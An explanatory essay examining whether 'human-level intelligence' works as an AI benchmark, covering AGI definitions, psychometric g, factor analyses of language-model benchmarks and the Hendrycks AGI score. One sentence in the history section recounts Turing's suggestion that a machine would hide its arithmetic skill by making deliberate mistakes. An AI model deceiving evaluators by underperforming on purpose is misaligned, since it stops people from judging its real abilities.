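# Is "human-level intelligence" a coherent benchmark for AI?

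## What do people mean by "human-level intelligence"?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has human-level intelligence if it matches people in intelligence. The idea is about as old as the computer. Researchers have long used it as a target, and forecasters, companies and journalists now treat it as a threshold, asking what year AI will cross it or whether it already has. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard, so many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said AGI may have arrived or become imminent.

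A mind can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, so its level can't be measured as a single quantity the way a child's height can. AI systems have produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, in the formal language of the proof-checking program Lean, and have moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have also found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Yet the AI researcher Joscha Bach complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first, and no person learns that way.

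### The history of the idea

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its first well-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Later writers simplified the game to one judge, one person and one machine, and called it the Turing test.

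Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Failure would therefore prove little, though success would count as evidence of thinking. An interrogator could also unmask a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, so Turing supposed that a well-programmed machine would hide this ability by making deliberate mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, and the event barely made the news, as Deni Ellis Béchard remarked in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

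The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it to warn of what new technologies would do to the balance of power. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could take a person's place in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

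Gubrud also expected AI systems to develop through unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence. He wrote that merely to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". A machine that could reason through a problem as a person does would not get tired, would have immediate access to calculating hardware, and could be copied without first needing twenty years of education.

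Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and others reinvented it. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he had been calling it "Real AI" but knew this was too provocative, since less ambitious AI is real too. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel writes that he liked the echo of g, the single general factor psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. But the word "general" bothered him, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

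The book's definition of general intelligence requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in full, and it doesn't mention humans. General intelligence can therefore be defined without reference to human ability. Goertzel has distinguished general intelligence from human-level intelligence, telling Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

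Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders, instead tied the idea to people's jobs. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage with his sample of jobs, which includes paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he answered that "humans do all of those things."

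A chart in Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, suggests that AI's progress may not fit a simple scale of intelligence. It plots that progress as a human age against the date, and the age falls over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and then to a 10-year-old child at a date that Nilsson left as two question marks.

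Company definitions came later. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the systems must do better than people rather than just equal them, but they may fall short on a minority of tasks, and only work with economic value counts. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets this definition beside Google's, which requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's, which describes AGI as the point at which AI can match people "at all tasks". A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

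In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) examined nine earlier definitions and case studies. They then distinguished two things that the term AGI combines, how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A narrow system handles one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for clarification. In their framework, physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required.

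*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives thresholds for levels of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an "Emerging" system as about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "Expert" system 90%, and a "Virtuoso" system 99%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso but narrow. A pocket calculator is superhuman and even narrower. Musser describes early large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, as general by contrast, but barely articulate.

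This grid improves on a single "AGI" threshold, but it still measures every level against people, so any problems with that comparison also apply to the grid.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key, that researchers use to compare systems. To judge whether a system's score is at the human level, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions. If law students average 70 per cent on the exam and the general public averages 35, a system that scores 50 is above the general public's baseline but below the law students'.

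Human-level intelligence is a coherent benchmark if someone could, even in principle, specify tasks, a scoring rule and a baseline such that passing would show human-level intelligence. No such benchmark exists, although there are benchmarks for algebra and translation. Whether one could exist depends first on what "human-level intelligence" means, and people use the term in at least four ways.

### Four readings of the claim

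- The total reading. Take all of a system's abilities together, and the sum or average is at least as high as a person's. Talk of one mind as simply "smarter" than another usually assumes something like this.
- The every-ability reading. The system at least equals a person on each ability separately, so that it has no weak spot. Microsoft's "all tasks" belongs here. Burnell and colleagues describe a more careful version, in which a system scores above the median of a human sample on all ten of their cognitive faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition.
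- The replacement reading. The system can do a person's work. Gubrud, Nilsson and OpenAI all define their target this way, and so do many surveys of experts, which ask about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a wording quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
- The profile reading. The system has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person. Turing's game comes nearest to it, because an unusual strength can give a machine away as easily as a weakness can.

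Some definitions sit between these. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, asks for both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult.

A hypothetical AI system shows how much the meanings of "human-level intelligence" differ. Suppose psychologists test it on six abilities and set each scale so that a typical adult scores 100.

| Ability | Typical adult | Imagined system |
|---|---|---|
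| Recalling facts | 100 | 190 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 200 |
| Understanding a text | 100 | 130 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 100 | 95 |
| Finding the way around a building | 100 | 55 |
| Learning a job from experience | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 600 | 700 |

The system is well above human level on the total reading, but it fails the every-ability reading and is far below human level on the last ability. Whether it can replace a person depends on the person's job. It might replace Nilsson's proofreader, but it would make a poor tour guide. It plainly fails the profile reading, because a person who scored 200 at arithmetic and 30 at learning from experience would be extremely unusual.

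If engineers raised the three low scores to 100, the system would pass the every-ability reading, but its profile would still be nothing like a person's. A system that scored 60 in every row would have a typical adult's even profile but fall short on the total and on each ability. A dishwashing machine takes over much of the work of one job on Nilsson's list but would score zero on all six tests. A system that equals people on every ability will also equal them in total, so long as the total gives no ability a negative weight, but no other reading reliably implies another. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system is at the human level.

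### Three conditions for a coherent benchmark

A speaker can always say which meaning of "human-level intelligence" they intend, so ambiguity alone does not make the idea incoherent. The harder question is whether any of these meanings works as a benchmark. To work as one, it must have a measurable quantity and a definite human level of that quantity, and it must be useful to know that a system has passed that level.

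Running speed is a helpful comparison. Speed is certainly a quantity, and although an Olympic sprinter and a median adult run at very different speeds, anyone can define the human level by naming a group. But "human-level speed" does badly on the last condition, because nothing of interest happens to a train or its passengers when it passes the pace of the fastest sprinter. Freezing point does better. It is a definite point on the temperature scale, and it is useful for a householder to know that the pipes have dropped below it.

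People disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity at all. The total reading most needs it to be one, since it adds different abilities together. The every-ability reading needs only a list of separate quantities, provided that somebody can say what belongs on the list. Nilsson's employment test uses its own quantity, the fraction of jobs done, although this may reflect the economy as much as it reflects minds.

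"Human-level" leaves open which humans set the level. Fletcher and Khan note that the company definitions could refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected one or an average of all humanity. Nilsson's test sets a standard above any individual, because nobody alive could do all the jobs on his list. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the variety among people that "human-level" is "not a definitional criterion but a sociological comparison". That conclusion seems too quick, because a sociological comparison can be exact if the group and the conditions are specified. The open question is whether any one group has a better claim than the others to set the "human" level.

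Another objection is that people are the wrong standard for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject human-centred definitions as inconsistent because humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is weak beside the best chess computers, and people think he is good at chess only because they compare him with other people. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to "human-level", which requires only that human ability mark a definite level, even if that level is unimpressive.

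Usefulness is the condition that advocates of the benchmark most often take for granted. A person's test score predicts a good deal beyond the test because human test takers are alike in many other ways. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests assume every test taker shares the basic features of human intelligence. An AI system may not share them. Davis adds that a new technology often changes the whole work process instead of doing what people did, so measuring its human-level abilities may be irrelevant to how useful it will be.

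## Is intelligence one quantity, in people or in machines?

The total reading of human-level intelligence makes most sense if intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether this is true of people, and much of the argument concerns a statistical pattern in test scores. Since 2023, researchers have found the same pattern in AI models, and in most studies it is stronger than in people.

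### One number from many tests

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Across a varied set of mental tests, the correlations are nearly always positive. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that this finding, called the positive manifold, has held up across many populations and cultures. Spearman explained it by a single hidden variable, general intelligence, or g.

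A small example shows how researchers get one number out of many correlations. Suppose a thousand people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two puzzle tests (completing patterns and rotating shapes in the head), with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Knowledge | Patterns | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Knowledge | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
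| Patterns | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rotation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The researcher rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. Here the variance is greatest when every test has a weight of ½. The researcher calculates it by multiplying each entry in the table by the weights of its row and column, then adding the results. The sixteen entries total 8.8, so the variance is ½ × ½ × 8.8, or 2.2. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.2 out of 4, or 55%, of the total variance.

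The researcher then finds the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first. This second sum gives each verbal test a weight of ½ and each puzzle test a weight of −½, so it separates people who are better with words from people who are better at puzzles. Its variance is 1, or 25% of the total, and two minor components make up the remaining 20%.

Each component would account for 25% of the variation in scores if the four tests were unrelated, and the first would account for 100% if they were perfectly correlated. In human data, the first typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer. One number therefore summarises people's abilities fairly well but leaves a lot out. If vocabulary and pattern-completion scores had a correlation of 0.3, someone whose vocabulary is better than 98% of people's would, on average, be better than only about 73% of people at completing patterns.

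Many researchers prefer factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but sets aside the part of each test's variance that no other test shares. Percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable, and neither are percentages from sets of tests of different sizes. If every correlation between tests is 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 48% of the variance in four tests but only 36% in twelve.

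### What g might be

The second component in the example resembles the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is the use of stored knowledge and skills. John Carroll's large 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies placed these two among several broad abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, which grew out of this work, has g at the top, the broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* bases its score for AI systems on this hierarchy. In the hierarchy, intelligence is both one quantity and several, much as a pupil can have a mark in each subject and an average across them.

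Psychologists disagree about whether g causes people to do well on tests or only summarizes their results, as a pupil's average mark does. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a well-established statistical regularity, from psychological g, a hypothesized single capacity that would explain it. Supporters of the hypothesis have described this capacity in different ways. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, Arthur Jensen as processing speed or neural efficiency, and others as a particular network in the brain.

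Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a positive manifold could arise without any general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Suppose there are ten unrelated elements and each test score is the sum of five. Two tests typically share two or three elements, and their correlation is the fraction they share, 0.4 or 0.6. A set of such tests will have a large first component, even though the example includes no general ability.

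According to mutualism, a theory from 2006, abilities start out separate in childhood and then help each other grow, as when reading builds a child's vocabulary and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. Process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's, but gives a special role to general-purpose processes, such as keeping attention on a goal. Many tests need these processes, so a person weak in them does badly on all of those tests.

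These theories have different implications for comparing machines with people. If g were processing speed or some other single capacity, a machine could have more or less of it than a person, and "human-level" could mean a definite amount. If g arises from overlapping elements or from the way children develop, it reflects how human minds are put together, and a machine made of other elements could pass the same tests without having any g.

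In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, rather than a single one. On this view, a single score leaves out most of what is worth knowing about someone's abilities.

Defenders of g reply that it predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and Krakauer cites evidence for this. Estimates of g from independently built sets of tests also correlate at above 0.95. If g were only a product of the choice of tests, those estimates should disagree much more.

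This evidence is a good reason to think g is useful. It is a less complete answer to Gardner, because sets of tests that all leave out music and dance can produce very similar estimates of g without measuring either ability. It also doesn't show that g is a single capacity, since g could predict performance without causing it, as a barometer predicts the weather. And because the evidence comes from people, it can't establish that a machine with a high score will do well in a job.

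### The same statistics applied to AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did this with 29 language models and 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for factor analysis, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the three-factor model fell short of the usual standards of fit.

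A much larger study pointed to one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. The average correlation among the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find human-style broad abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, under the general factor. Kearns reports that no statistical model with those divisions fitted acceptably. The model that fitted had a single extra factor, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The AI models therefore showed a positive manifold, as people do, but not the human hierarchy of abilities beneath it. Krakauer adds that Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence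 and likened the general factor to crystallized intelligence.

Newer models give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard, and found that the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times.

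Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. If doing a job were a separate ability from passing exams, these four should have formed their own factor, but they didn't under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A single factor doesn't fully explain the scores either. Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with others.

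The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. One common rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, and the second component in the worked example falls just below that. A stricter rule keeps a component only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce. Zhu mentions another study that found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to the choice of tests and suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

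Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer divided the models into periods and compared them on four of the benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the year from March 2023 to 80% in the middle of 2024 and 64% from September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that laboratories at first all enlarged the same kind of model, which improved every skill together, and later began to specialise.

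The figure of 64% is weak evidence, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random, which removes any real relation between benchmarks. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen by chance more often. A fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks is better supported, but it too is based on only seven models in each period.

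After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative. Krakauer offers this as another sign that models specialise, gaining one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero. A positive leftover on one benchmark therefore requires negative ones elsewhere, and the average correlation must be close to −0.25 (Krakauer's is −0.24). The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

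The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach and assumes a single dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

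Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. Its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Epoch AI says the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test but warns that its absolute values are meaningless by themselves. The scale is fixed by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Both are AI models, so a score of 150 does not indicate anything about people.

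In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham checked the assumption by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks with software tools but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

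### Why the scores rise together

A positive manifold, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, can arise in AI models for reasons that psychologists seldom have to consider. The simplest is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose one old model scores 20 on mathematics and 30 on reading, and another scores 30 on mathematics and 20 on reading. One new model scores 80 on mathematics and 90 on reading, and another scores 90 on mathematics and 80 on reading. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at reading, yet across all four models the correlation between the two scores is 0.95.

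Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and cautions that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score predicted by each model's release date from its actual score and repeating the analysis. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share falls from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the general factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common falls from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. Release dates therefore explain part of the general factor, but much of it remains among models of the same age. Zhu also points out that the correction removes real progress, since later models came out later partly because someone first had to work out how to make them better.

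Models of the same age still differ in size. Kearns argues that a general factor in language models is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values a developer adjusts in training. Larger models do better on most tasks, and people have no comparable design setting. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Size might work by increasing a real general ability or by giving a model room for more separate skills, so this result doesn't rule out a real general ability.

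Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. A laboratory with more money can pay for improvements in programming, mathematics and translation at once, just as a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team than a poor one, even though playing the violin doesn't make anyone better at football.

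Burnham describes two possible worlds, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In the contingent world, developers work on each ability separately and improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

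A better test would be a task so unusual that no developer had trained for it. If the general factor still predicted models' scores on it, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Human tests and AI benchmarks are also built differently. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) explains that designers of human tests define an ability and then try to rule out every other cause of a high score. Benchmark designers mostly collect a very large number of tasks and treat them as a sample of the ability. This is practical because models don't get tired. But people or machines can use intelligence in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a sample covers it. A general factor in benchmark scores may therefore summarise only the kinds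 of task people have thought to collect.

### Putting people and machines on one scale

Even if AI models share a real general ability, that ability may not have a human level. A factor describes differences within a group. If every model's arithmetic score rose by 40 points, the correlations between tests would not change, because they depend only on how each model differs from the average. The general factor would therefore stay the same, yet models that had been far below people at arithmetic might now be far above them.

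The imagined system in the earlier table, which scores 200 for arithmetic and 30 for learning a job, is another example. If engineers built ten versions of it, each scoring five points higher than the last on all six abilities, a single component would account for 100% of the differences among them, even though none would have a profile anything like a person's.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested whether the same things are difficult for people and models. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use with people, and recruited a few volunteers for comparison. In one test, boxes hide tokens, and the test-taker has to find them all without opening boxes needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so the hard part for them was remembering.

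The models always had access to the record, but several scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have. Part of the trouble may be reading the pictures, because GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

The other results also show differences in kind. On a test of completing patterns, people did better with pictures (81%, from an earlier study) than with strings of symbols (about 43%, from nine people). The models did better with text, and on text the best of them equalled or beat people on all three tests. People largely agreed about which versions of the tests were harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human order of difficulty about as closely as people matched one another, while the other eight models did not match it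 or tended towards the opposite order. Eleven young adults are far too few to establish a human level, but their results are enough to show that two test-takers with similar totals can fail for different reasons.

Psychologists have a name for what a fair comparison requires. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

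score = τ + λ × ability + error,

where τ is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and λ is the amount by which each extra unit of ability raises the score. Strong invariance requires every test to have the same τ and the same λ in both groups. People with equal ability can then expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to.

Otherwise, people with the same ability can get different scores. For example, a recent immigrant may be as good at arithmetic as a native speaker but score lower on problems written in English because the questions are hard to read. In the formula, τ is lower for immigrants. The difference in average scores is real but is partly a difference in English, so a researcher would be wrong to report it as a difference in arithmetic.

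*Position* (2025) treats measurement invariance as necessary for comparing people with language models, and recommends estimating the formula's values separately from human and machine answers to see whether they match. Psychologists already run this kind of check when they take a test from one human group to another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can assume a test that is valid for people is also valid for models.

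A failed check doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the method may be at fault, in which case researchers should redesign the test for computational systems. But until someone makes the check, equal scores don't establish equal ability.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on Epoch AI's scale by entering published human scores into the formula as though each group of people were a model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans came out as more capable than experts in their own fields. The formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, estimated largely from the results of AI models. Average people therefore earned a lot of credit for answering visual puzzles and common-sense questions, which had been hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult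 science exams.

This strange result arose partly because the Lab had no scores for average people on the hardest benchmarks. When it filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, whose rating was still too high. The Lab's main analysis removes the eight benchmarks whose relative difficulty differs most between people and machines. On the remaining thirty, which are mostly technical and scientific, the human groups fall in a sensible order, from 0.55 for average humans to 2.54 for experts in a field and 4.53 for top performers. But this scale has a human level only because it leaves out several of the tasks that people find easiest and machines have found hardest.

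## Can unlike abilities be combined into one score?

Dropping a task from a scale is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Anyone who adds unlike abilities together has to choose weights, and the choice can decide whether a machine ranks above a person or below. Suppose two AI systems and a person take tests of three abilities, each with a maximum score of 100:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory for new experience |
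|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 95 | 80 | 10 |
| System Q | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | 90 |

With equal weights, the person comes first with an average of 66.7, Q is second with 63.3 and P is last with 61.7. Suppose a researcher thinks that knowledge matters most and memory least, and so weights knowledge at 0.5, reasoning at 0.3 and memory at 0.2. P then scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 73.5, Q scores 63 and the person scores 61. The order is reversed, although the test scores are the same. A smaller change in the weights can also alter the order. If knowledge and reasoning count equally, P overtakes the person once memory's weight drops from 33% to below about 29%.

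Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how hard each test is. If the examiners replaced some of the easy knowledge questions with obscure ones, the knowledge scores might fall to 90 for P, 40 for Q and 25 for the person. P would then have the highest average, 60, against 58.3 for the person and 56.7 for Q. Nobody's knowledge would have changed, and the order on the knowledge test would be the same.

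A researcher could also multiply the three scores and take the cube root of the product. This geometric mean is about 42 for P, 63 for Q and 65 for the person. In an ordinary average, a point gained on one ability makes up for a point lost on another. In a geometric mean, equal proportional changes have equal effects, so P would gain as much by doubling its memory score from 10 to 20 as by doubling its knowledge score to an impossible 190.

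### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues, is the best-known attempt to combine a real system's abilities into one score. The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, leaves out physical ones such as dexterity and touch, and scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. A score of 100% means a system matches a well-educated adult.

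| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts, and each part is worth a certain number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. The framework describes tasks without fixing the questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and two graders may disagree.

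The zero for storing long-term memories stands out because the sample tasks are easy for most people. They include recalling the name of someone they met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from its users. Developers can get around this by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read each time, which uses its large working memory in place of long-term memory, but Khoja and Hiscott consider this impractical over weeks or months. They expected most of the other gaps to close through ordinary engineering, but thought this one would need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024.

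Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics earns no more than human-level mathematics. This cap matters a lot for a system with very uneven abilities. The imagined system in the first section scored 700 points against a typical adult's 600, thanks to its scores of 190 for recalling facts and 200 for arithmetic. If each ability were capped at 100, it would score 480, or 80% of the adult's total.

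The cap also means that a system can reach 100% only with full marks on every ability, whatever positive weights are used. A score of 100% therefore matches the every-ability reading of human-level intelligence, and the choice of weights doesn't need defending at that point. The weights still matter little just below 100%, because a system with half marks or less on any ability can't score above 95%. In 2025, Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

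The weights matter a great deal for scores in the middle of the scale. If a researcher doubled the weights of knowledge, literacy and mathematics and shrank the other seven equally to make room, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 74%. A researcher who thought general intelligence requires the ability to learn from experience might give memory storage 40% of the marks, which would lower GPT-5's score to 38%. Some of the smaller weights are hard to justify. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while fluency in producing words and ideas is worth 6.

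The ten abilities also overlap, so a single weakness can lower several of a system's scores. GPT-5's trouble with images lowers its scores for visual processing, working memory and speed, all of which include visual tasks, and probably its reasoning score too. Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of completing visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. They conclude that most of the missing reasoning points reflect poor perception. Visual ability therefore counts for more than 10% of the total in practice.

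Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their weights as one of many possible choices, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

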